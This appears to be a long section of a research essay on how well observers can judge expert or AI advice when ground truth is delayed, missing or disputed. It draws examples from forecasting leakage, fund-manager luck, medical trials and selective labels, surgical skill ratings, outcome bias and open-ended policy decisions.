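Forecasts take time to resolve, so researchers often test AI forecasters on past questions and tell them to pretend not to know what happened next. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) identifies several ways the answers can leak.

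A question's inclusion in a test can reveal its answer. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because otherwise the question would still be open. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for a similar reason.

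Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports can be worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One test included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that test were too specific to be realistic, though they admit this estimate is subjective.

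Web searches also leak later information, even with a date filter. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and today's search engines rank old pages by what later turned out to matter. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the attack on the US Capitol that made the date famous happened in 2021. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), an audit of two search engines on about 390 resolved questions, found that such leaks were widespread and substantially inflated measured accuracy.

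A model's official training cutoff does not rule out leaks either. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. The answer may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a possible visit. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. The live questions on Metaculus avoid all of these leaks, but testers have to wait for the answers.

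### Paying for a lucky record

Bailey and colleagues describe a fraud that needs no forecasting skill. A swindler emails 10,240 people, telling half that the market will rise next month and half that it will fall. The swindler then drops everyone who got the wrong prediction and repeats the trick with the rest. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct predictions in a row and may be ready to hand over their savings.

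In *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015) used the same method in a laboratory. They gave 378 students in Thailand and Singapore tokens to bet on five coin flips. The students supplied the coins and flipped them in front of everyone. Each student had five sealed envelopes, each containing a prediction for one flip. Students could pay 10 tokens to open an envelope before betting, or open it for free afterwards. The researchers had divided the predictions so that about half would be right whichever way the coin landed.

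Most students rightly ignored the first envelope. About 9% of them bought the second prediction if the first had been right. Among those who had seen four correct predictions in a row, 43% bought the fifth. At most about 4% of students with a mixed record bought a prediction in any round. Curiosity can't fully explain the increase, because everyone could open the envelope for free moments later, and most buyers bet on the outcome it predicted. Students who did better on a probability test responded to streaks much as the others did.

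The predictions cost less than 20 US cents each, so buyers risked little. Still, these students had good reason to know that nobody can predict a fair coin. Investors can't be as sure that a fund manager or an AI trader is only guessing, so a lucky run will probably impress them more.

Explaining where the predictions come from seems to help. Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024), in *When Transparency Fails*, repeated the experiment with 750 students. After four correct predictions, 36% of students bought the fifth, but only 16% did if the researchers had shown them at the start how the predictions were divided up. When the payment went to a charity, the figures rose to 90% without the explanation and 45% with it. Only about a dozen students in each group saw four correct predictions, so these percentages are very rough. More students saw three correct predictions, and among them the explanation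 lowered the share who paid for the next one from 27% to 12%.

People also choose investment experts by past success, even when the experts are guessing. In an experiment by Huber, Kirchler and Stöckl (2010), which Powdthavee and Riyanto summarise, people could bet on a simulated coin toss themselves or pay an "expert" whose choices were random. Those who paid tended to pick experts who had been right before. Staying with the same expert cost less than switching, which may partly explain this pattern.

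A theory by the economists Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos explains why investors might treat fund managers the same way. People expect luck to even out quickly, so they underestimate how often an average manager will do well several years running. When one does, they conclude the manager must be skilled. But if 1,000 managers each have a 50% chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 will beat it five years in a row. Suppose one manager in 20 is skilled and beats the market in 60% of years, while the rest do so in 50%. Five good years raise the probability that a manager is skilled from 5% to only about 12%.

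Investors often can't see how many managers started out. Bailey and colleagues note that large fund companies tend to close funds that perform badly, so the remaining funds look better as a group than the company's full record would.

### Scoring verdicts with later prices

As in chess, researchers can count false rejections as well as false acceptances, because a stock's later price is public whether or not anyone bought it. This works only for orders too small to move the price.

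A single result is almost no evidence of whether a verdict was right. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is 0.5, an investor who rightly accepts it still has a 31% chance of doing worse than the safe investment in the first year. Verdicts on individual trades give researchers many more results. Suppose the trades an observer approves do 0.2 percentage points better over five days, on average, than the ones they reject, and each result varies by luck with a standard deviation of 4 points. The expected difference would reach 1.96 standard errors after about 6,100 verdicts, half of them approvals, which would take about 100 hours at a minute each. Researchers would need even more verdicts if the observer judged several trades on the same day, because the results would partly depend on the same events.

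As with forecasts, even a large sample can't show which individual verdicts were right. The number of observers also matters, because the best record among 100 people who approve trades at random will look as impressive as the best of 100 worthless strategies.

Researchers can avoid waiting for later prices by using artificial ones. If they generate a random series and pick the best of many trading rules, as Bailey and colleagues did, they know the rule is worthless. They can also build a real pattern into another series and find a rule that exploits it. They could then show observers both backtests, with or without the number of rules tried, and score the verdicts immediately. This would measure how well people can tell an overfitted backtest from a sound one. However, real markets also change over time, so a strategy that was sound when an observer approved it can stop working.

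## Medical decisions whose outcomes arrive later

A stock's later price is public whether or not anyone bought it, but in medicine much of the information needed to check a decision is missing. If a patient has an operation, nobody finds out how they would have done without it. If no doctor orders a test, the disease may never enter the record. The outcomes that do become known can take from a day to several decades.

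Partly because of these gaps, studies that ask lay people to judge medical advice from AI mostly score those judgements against doctors' opinions. The studies that use patients' outcomes mostly concern expert observers.

### From a biopsy to a death

| Ground truth | Usual wait | What it shows | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy or laboratory result | Hours to days | Whether the disease was present | Exists only for tested patients |
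| Diagnosis during follow-up | Months to years | Whether an all-clear was wrong | New disease can look like missed disease |
| Complication | Days to weeks | Whether treatment did harm | Depends on definitions and honest reporting |
| Death | Days to decades | Whether the patient survived | Often rare, slow or due to something else |

A biopsy usually shows within days whether a breast lump is cancer, though pathologists disagree about some borderline samples. It can't show whether finding the cancer helped the patient, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Death is an outcome that matters far more to the patient than a biopsy result, and it is hard to record wrongly. But people also die for reasons unrelated to the decision, and a study that counts deaths may need many thousands of patients.

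Researchers therefore often measure a *surrogate outcome* in place of the outcome patients care about, because the surrogate arrives sooner or happens more often. For example, they use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes and tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

A well-known failure of a surrogate involved heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats, who were more likely to die suddenly. Doctors prescribed them encainide and flecainide because these drugs reduced the irregular beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported by Echt, Liebson and colleagues in 1991, researchers confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. An observer who judged the prescriptions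 only by the patients' heart tracings would have approved them.

The drugs evidently affected survival in a way the tracings didn't show. A surrogate is safe to rely on only if the treatment changes the real outcome almost entirely through the surrogate, and researchers can't establish that without measuring both. In *When medical AI is lifesaving* (April 2024), Topol noted that most of the 88 published randomised trials of medical AI had measured intermediate results, such as finding a polyp, and that none had aimed mainly at reducing deaths.

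### Interval cancers in a Swedish trial

The largest trial of AI in cancer screening so far also relied on a surrogate. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on almost 106,000 Swedish women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software determined whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. Lead author Kristina Lang explains in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that researchers use the interval cancer rate as a surrogate because deaths from breast cancer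 take so long to evaluate.

Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the counts:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The 12% fall in interval cancers that newspapers reported could easily be chance, since it is a difference of 11 cancers and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial set out only to show that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly succeeded. A trial would need about 570,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 12%. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), England's new trial will involve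 nearly 700,000 women in total.

The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but it is hard to interpret because about two thirds of it comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not that spared anyone a later diagnosis. If AI had prevented no interval cancers, both groups would have had 93, and sensitivity in the AI group would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%.

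Random groups of nearly equal size should contain about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in one group and 355 in the other. A gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in fifty. Finding the extra 65 cancers early was a benefit if most of them would have become dangerous after the two years. If they would never have caused harm, the women had treatment they didn't need, even though sensitivity went up. Only longer follow-up can show which is true. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), points out that the trial did not evaluate long-term outcomes and tested a single AI system in one country.

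### The outcome under the other choice

Every patient has one outcome if doctors treat them and another if they don't, and only one of the two happens. Comparing treated patients with untreated ones doesn't reliably show what treatment does, because doctors choose whom to treat. Suppose surgeons operate on 100 very ill patients, of whom 20 die, and leave 100 mildly ill patients alone, of whom 5 die. If 40 of the very ill patients would have died without the operation, it halved their risk, even though their death rate was four times that of the untreated patients.

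A randomised trial provides the missing comparison for groups. Chance decides who gets the treatment, so the two groups are alike on average and the untreated group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated group without treatment. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a rare trial with death as the main outcome, covering 15,965 hospital patients and 39 physicians in Taiwan. An AI system estimated each patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In the intervention group, doctors received its report, plus a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from a 30% reduction to a 1% reduction, so the true benefit could be substantial or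 almost nothing.

If the measured difference is right, the alerts prevented a net 7 or so deaths per 1,000 patients, but nobody can identify the patients they saved, and the trial doesn't show how many there were. The alerts may have saved 7 people in every 1,000 and harmed no one, in which case the 36 who died would have died anyway. In principle, they could also have saved all 43 people who would otherwise have died and killed 36 others by prompting harmful treatment. Both accounts produce the same death rates. The second is medically absurd for a warning message, but ruling it out takes medical knowledge that the trial's counts don't provide. A milder version of it is quite plausible for a dangerous operation, which could save some patients and kill a smaller number of others.

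A trial can therefore show whether acting on such alerts is a good policy, but not whether a doctor was right to act on one alert. Researchers could also test an observer by randomly deciding whether a hospital follows the observer's verdicts, but this too would evaluate the verdicts only as a whole.

### Results that exist only for tested patients

Missing outcomes distort the record even more when someone's judgement determines which ones are missing. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave this problem its name, and its main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample. Similarly, doctors decide which patients get a test, so the results are known only for those patients.

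Suppose 1,000 people come to a hospital with chest pain, and 80 of them have a blocked artery. Doctors send everyone with an abnormal ECG for a definitive test. They also test a few patients with normal ECGs who seem very unwell for other reasons.

| | All patients | Blocked artery | Tested patients | Blocked artery among tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal ECG | 200 | 40 (20%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
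| Normal ECG | 800 | 40 (5%) | 80 | 30 (37.5%) |

An abnormal ECG quadruples the risk. But doctors tested patients with normal ECGs only when something else was badly wrong, so the test results alone make a normal ECG look nearly twice as dangerous as an abnormal one. The hospital also sent 720 people home untested, 10 of whom had a blocked artery. An observer who approved all 720 decisions would make 10 false acceptances, none of which appear in the test results.

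In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found such a reversal in real patients. They trained three AI models to predict from an ECG whether a patient would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, using only patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. They measured performance by the chance that a model gives a patient with the outcome a higher risk score than a patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Among the catheterised patients, the models scored between 0.74 and 0.77. Among untested patients, on whom a hospital would most want to use the models, they scored between 0.38 and 0.48 at predicting major cardiovascular events in the next 30 days, which is worse than guessing.

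The comparison is less exact because the two groups had different outcomes. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some missed heart disease causes no event within 30 days, and that some events have other causes. But their other results support the explanation. Models trained to predict the kinds of heart attack that show up on an ECG still scored about 0.7. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.31.

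Treatment decisions can also hide outcomes. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest, many of whom were in a coma. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody will know whether they could have recovered, in many cases because doctors withdrew life support. If a doctor wrongly predicts that a patient won't wake up and the family agrees to stop treatment, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct. An overseer who approves a bad trade eventually sees the loss, but approving the end of treatment removes the evidence that would have shown the mistake. If researchers count all such deaths as failures to recover, a model trained on them mostly learns to predict when doctors will withdraw life support.

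For patients whose outcomes were unknown, Shen and colleagues used experts' estimates of what would have happened. They found that models that performed similarly on the known outcomes could predict very different chances of recovery for these patients. A good score on the known cases is therefore weak evidence of how well a model performs in the cases where families most need advice.

Researchers can partly remedy this by using differences in leniency between decision makers, a method Lakkaraju and colleagues call *contraction*. Suppose the most lenient judge in a court releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a stricter judge releases 70 of 100 similar ones. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 20 that an algorithm rates riskiest. The remaining 70 were all released, so researchers know how they behaved and can compare them directly with the strict judge's 70.

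The same method could score a lay overseer who vetoes some of the decisions that a permissive doctor carried out. It can't assess the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed. It also works only if the decision makers received similar cases, which is doubtful if the most experienced doctors get the hardest patients.

### Lay people judging medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 health questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online medical service, and used the language model GPT-3 to generate answers to the same questions. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to work.

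Four physicians rated each AI answer as accurate, possibly accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers sorted the answers into high and low accuracy. They selected 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 answers from doctors. In each of three experiments, about 100 online participants each saw ten answers chosen at random from this set.

In the second experiment, participants didn't know who had written the answers. They called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate AI answers, and 81% of the doctors' answers. If the physicians' ratings are the ground truth, participants detected inaccurate AI answers with a sensitivity of 13% and a specificity of 95%. This gives a *d'* of about 0.5, lower than in any condition of the face recognition study. Participants also said they would be about as likely to follow the inaccurate advice as the accurate advice, with averages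 of 3.85 and 4.00 out of 5.

The answer key was harsh on the AI's answers. An answer counted as inaccurate if three physicians chose "maybe" and the fourth chose "yes", even though none had called it wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the two, whereas physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers clearly lower. Participants were therefore probably reasonable to accept some of the answers that the key counted as inaccurate.

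Still, participants showed little ability to tell good answers from bad. In the first experiment, they were right about 50% of the time when guessing whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, and they were about equally confident when right and wrong. In the third experiment, labelling AI answers as written by a doctor raised trust in the accurate ones but had no significant effect on trust in the inaccurate ones.

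Nobody in the study was ill, and no patient followed the advice, so Shekar and colleagues can't show how much harm the advice would have done. The answers averaged only about 40 to 50 words, and participants couldn't ask follow-up questions.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) let people converse with LLMs instead. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

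Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors read the scenarios and listed the relevant conditions. The ground truth was again medical opinion, which could not be checked against outcomes because the patients were fictional.

On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

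Participants often gave the models too little information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message described only part of the problem. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations. Even when a model mentioned one, many participants left it out of their final answer.

This last step is the closest the study comes to testing lay verdicts. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Someone who picked at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the participants' judgement improved on chance by less than 5 percentage points. Some of that improvement may have come from conditions they thought of themselves.

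A few participants had better methods. One seems to have deliberately withheld a symptom and later used it to check the model's suggestions. Others relied on the AI's manner, including one who said it had seemed "pretty confident".

The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models were already old when the study appeared. Newer models probably ask better questions, which would help with the incomplete descriptions, but it is less clear that they would help people choose between a right and a wrong suggestion. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results barely predicted how real people did, so developers still need human trials.

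### Surgeons on video

Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, checked observers' judgements against what happened to real patients, though the observers were experts. They asked 20 surgeons in Michigan for one video each of themselves performing a gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons, who didn't know who was operating, rated each video for technical skill. The researchers then compared the ratings with the records of 10,343 patients, adjusting for each patient's risk.

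Patients of the five lowest-rated surgeons had complications 14.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the five highest-rated. The patients' death rates were 0.26% and 0.05%, respectively. The physician Sharma notes in *Better Surgeons Get Better Results* that the lowest-rated surgeons also took longer to operate (137 minutes compared with 98) and that their patients needed a second operation twice as often.

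The raters saw only the video, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced them, and one video gave them some information about a surgeon's whole practice. This resembles the forecasting results, in which written reasons predicted a person's overall accuracy much better than they predicted the accuracy of a single forecast. The study doesn't show whether the raters could have predicted which patients would have complications.

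It also shows why researchers use complications instead of deaths. At the rates above, two surgeons would each need about 77 operations for the expected gap in complications to reach 1.96 standard errors. For deaths, each would need about 2,700, or around 18 years of work at 150 operations a year.

A letter to the journal under the same title, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), objected that gastric bypass is a fairly standard procedure and that the result might not hold for other operations. Later work partly supports this. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* compared the same kind of ratings with results for another obesity operation, sleeve gastrectomy. Complication rates showed no pattern, at 5.7% for the top-rated surgeons, 6.4% for the middle group and 5.5% for the bottom group. In *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic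 Sleeve Gastrectomy*, raters watched videos of the sleeve operation itself. Overall complication rates still didn't differ significantly, though top-rated surgeons had fewer haemorrhages, obstructions and repeat operations.

How well raters appear to judge surgery also depends on the outcome chosen. In *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016) followed up gastric bypass patients and found that those of highly rated surgeons had lost no more weight after a year than those of poorly rated ones. Visible skill apparently helps a patient get through the operation safely, but how much the patient benefits afterwards depends on other things, so scoring the raters on weight loss would make them look unable to judge surgery.

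Lay people's ratings can come surprisingly close to those of experts. In *Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills* (2014), Chen, White and colleagues had hundreds of online workers without surgical training score a video of robotic suturing. Their average score was almost identical to that of ten expert surgeons. But agreement on one video is weak evidence, because a crowd that gave every competent-looking video the same score could also match the experts on one of them. *Measuring to Improve* (Ghani, Miller and colleagues, 2016) is more convincing because it used videos from 12 surgeons, and the crowd and the experts largely agreed on which surgeons were weakest.

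Both studies used other surgeons' opinion as the ground truth. Combining them with Birkmeyer's result does not show that crowds can predict complications. If crowd ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with expert ratings, and expert ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with good outcomes, the correlation between crowd ratings and good outcomes could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. The crowd might share only the part of the experts' opinion that is unrelated to patients' safety, such as a liking for smooth movements.

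### Satisfied patients

Patients usually judge their doctors without the knowledge to make the doctors' decisions themselves. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) compared such judgements with later deaths, using a national US survey in which adults rated how well their doctors communicated and how good their care was overall. The researchers followed more than 36,000 respondents for an average of almost four years. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). The most satisfied patients also spent more on health care and were more likely to go into hospital.

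One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by ordering tests and treatments that do more harm than good. Another is that seriously ill people see their doctors more often and come to value them, and that the study didn't fully adjust for illness. The study wasn't randomised, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Glickman, Boulding and colleagues (2010) found the opposite among hospitals treating heart attacks, where higher satisfaction went with lower mortality. Together, the two results are poor evidence that satisfaction harms patients, but they show that it is an unreliable guide to whether the medical decisions were right. Patients who can tell that a doctor listened to them usually still can't tell whether the doctor should have prescribed the drug.

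### Judging the decision after seeing the outcome

Patients who rate their care usually know how it turned out, and that knowledge alone changes people's verdicts. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and asked how good the thinking behind each decision was. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. In some versions the operation succeeded, and in others the man died.

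The students rated the decision higher when the man lived, although both versions gave them the same facts about the risks and benefits. The doctor could not have known the outcome, so the outcome was no reason to change the rating. When asked, many of the students agreed that outcomes should not affect such judgements.

Experts show the bias too. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney had 112 anaesthetists review cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

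This bias can make an observer who knows no medicine look perfect. Suppose 100 patients have the operation in Baron and Hershey's example, and 8 die even though the decision to operate was sound in every case. The observer sees the outcomes first, approves the 92 operations that went well and rejects the other 8. Scored against the outcomes, this observer is right every time, while one who correctly approves all 100 in advance scores 92%.

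Researchers need to record observers' verdicts before the observers learn the outcome. Hiding the outcome in the case notes may not be enough, because the choice of cases can give it away. If a hospital asks an observer to review only operations after which the patient died, the observer knows the outcome before reading the notes. The cases should include good outcomes as well as bad ones.

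## Which results carry over to decisions that never resolve

Medical outcomes may be late or missing, but most people agree that surviving an operation is better than dying from it. An *open-ended decision* has no single correct answer, and no later event shows whether it was right. Governments and research funders make many such decisions and may come to rely on superhuman advice about them. Whether results from chess or forecasting apply to that advice depends on what we would lack to score it.

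### A pension age and a research budget

Suppose an AI system advises a government to raise the state pension age from 65 to 67. Within a few years, statisticians will know how much the government spends on pensions and how many 66-year-olds have jobs. They can also estimate what those figures would have been without the change by comparing people born just before the cutoff date with people born just after it. Long-term effects are much harder to estimate, because later governments will change taxes, benefits and perhaps the pension age itself, and there is no date on which the effects are complete.

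Even a full list of the effects would not settle whether the advice was good. Suppose the change is worth $8 billion a year to younger taxpayers and costs older workers, mostly people in physically demanding jobs, the equivalent of $5 billion. Someone who values every dollar equally will approve, but someone who thinks a dollar lost by these workers matters twice as much as a dollar gained by a taxpayer will put the loss at $10 billion and object. The verdict changes when the workers' dollars are given more than 1.6 times the weight of the taxpayers'. Because the two people agree on every fact, no record could show that either of them made a false acceptance or a false rejection.

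Suppose an AI system controls a medical charity's budget. It commits the money for ten years to drugs that clear a protein from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and turns down a proposal to study infections as a possible cause. Each drug trial will produce a result, but if the trials fail, the protein could be the wrong target or the patients could have received the drugs too late. Nobody will learn what the charity would have discovered about infections. A laboratory method from a failed trial might also lead to a treatment for another disease 30 years later, so there is no obvious time to stop counting the benefits.

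The usual substitute for an outcome is the opinion of other experts, which is unreliable even for finished work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. These figures are consistent with each committee accepting one paper in four. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would disagree on 37.5% of the papers, so expert review removed only about a third of the disagreement expected by chance. A research programme that hasn't started yet is presumably harder to judge than a finished paper. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) makes a similar point about ordinary work,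 where people may not agree that a task was done well even after it is complete.

### How the five settings compare

The table describes the five settings in their usual form, with the pension decision added for contrast.

| Setting | One correct answer? | How exact is the ground truth? | Delay | Luck | Is the rejected option's outcome known? | Present capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
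| Chess | One result under perfect play, though several moves may achieve it | Exact with up to seven pieces, otherwise a close estimate | Seconds | None in the engine's score | Yes | Engines far ahead of everyone |
| Forecasting | One outcome, but the true probability is unknown | Good for the outcome | Days to years | Large on a single question | Yes, except for "what if" questions | AI level with the best people and ahead of the public |
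| Proofs | Yes | Exact for the formal statement | Minutes to hours after formalisation | None | Yes | AI proves theorems that had defeated experts |
| Trading | No, because it depends on how much risk the investor wants | Exact for prices, poor for skill | Often decades for a strategy | Very large | Yes, for small orders | No reliable AI advantage shown |
| Medicine | Often for a diagnosis, less often for a treatment | From a biopsy to doctors' opinions | Hours to decades | Large for a single patient | Only on average, in randomised trials | AI ahead of lay people, varies against doctors |
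| Pension age | No | Partial and disputed | No end point | Large | Only for some short-term effects | Unmeasured |

The settings most like open-ended decisions seem to have the weakest ground truth. This is partly true by definition, because weak ground truth is part of what makes a decision open-ended. A fair test has to judge likeness by other criteria, such as whether people with different values would choose differently, whether each case is new and whether people react to the decision. By those criteria, medicine is closest to the pension decision and chess and proofs are furthest from it, so the pattern holds at the two ends of the range.

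Trading doesn't fit the pattern. Investors mostly agree that they want more money for the same risk, and the price of a stock they rejected is public. Yet it can take decades to find out whether someone was right to accept a trading strategy, whereas a laboratory can settle some medical diagnoses within days.

Whether a result transfers depends more on why the ground truth is weak than on how weak it is. In trading and forecasting, most of the difficulty comes from luck, which researchers can average out with enough cases. In medicine, randomised trials can provide the missing comparison with what would have happened under another treatment, at least for groups. Neither method can settle how much weight the two people in the pension example should give to older workers' losses. A study of 10,000 trades may therefore measure observers' skill very precisely without revealing anything about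 that part of the pension decision.

The exact settings also contain open-ended decisions, such as choosing what to prove, which is a small version of choosing a research programme. Researchers usually leave these decisions out of their tests. Lean can check whether a theorem follows from the axioms, but mathematicians still disagreed about which of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were worth having.

### When experience teaches good judgement

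The psychologist Robin Hogarth, in *Educating Intuition* (2001), distinguished *kind* learning environments, where people get prompt and accurate feedback on their judgements, from *wicked* ones, where the feedback is missing, late or misleading. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for detecting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He felt each patient's tongue with unwashed hands, and his predictions were usually right because he was spreading the disease, though each correct one must have made him more confident.

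*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines a learning environment as kind if the setting where people learn matches the setting where they use what they have learned, and wicked if it does not. By this definition, years of checking chess moves against an engine prepare people well for judging more chess moves, but could mislead them when they judge pension policy.

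In *Competence in Experts* (1992), James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experts had performed in earlier studies. He listed chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters as good, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts as poor, and physicians as both. Experts tended to do well when their tasks were repetitive and fairly predictable, gave feedback, could be broken into parts, and concerned things rather than people's behaviour. The pension decision has few of these features. However, Shanteau compared experts' own decisions, so his ranking may not apply to lay people judging someone else's.

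Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied the skilled intuition of people such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting someone's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available clues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had long practice with good feedback. A regular environment can still involve luck, as in poker, where players can learn good judgement even though the best play often loses.

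Kahneman and Klein also warned that feeling confident is no evidence that either condition holds. Skill can be uneven even within one profession. An anaesthetist soon sees whether a patient reacts badly, while a radiologist may never find out whether a diagnosis was right.

These accounts are mostly about intuition that people acquire through experience. A reader who checks which axioms a Lean proof uses is following a rule that works without feedback. Time for reflection can help too, as it did for the undergraduates who reread attempted proofs. Without feedback, it is therefore hard to develop an instinct for good pension advice, but that doesn't rule out other ways of judging the advice.

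### Why observers' errors might carry over

The main argument that these results carry over is that the same people will judge the open-ended decisions with the same habits. Observers in the earlier studies preferred longer forecasting rationales, trusted confident advisers and accepted fluent explanations of the wrong circuit. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour when people rated chatbots' answers to interdisciplinary questions. The raters often mixed up criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency, and relied more on fluency and structure as the tasks became denser. Each of the three rounds changed both the tasks and the rating forms, though, so the new forms or the raters' fatigue could explain some of the shift.

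The same habit can produce different error rates in different settings. Suppose an observer's verdicts correlate at 0.62 with the length of the text, as the forecasters' ratings did, and the observer uses no other clue. On the reasoning problems, where length correlated at 0.27 with accuracy, those verdicts would correlate at about 0.17 with accuracy (0.62 × 0.27). In the forecasting tournament, where length correlated at −0.03 with accuracy, they would correlate at about −0.02. To predict this observer's reliability on pension policy, researchers would need to know how well length tracks good advice there, which requires the missing ground truth.

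The habit of judging text by its style is still a reason for caution, because an AI system can write long, confident and fluent text about anything. Evidence that style can mislead people therefore seems more likely to carry over than evidence that people judge well when style happens to go with quality.

Another argument for transfer is that judging is often easier than producing. A person can take an hour to solve a sudoku but only a minute to check it. The player who won the first deception chess game also had the impression that judging moves was easier than finding them, although the advisers may not have been strong enough to test this.

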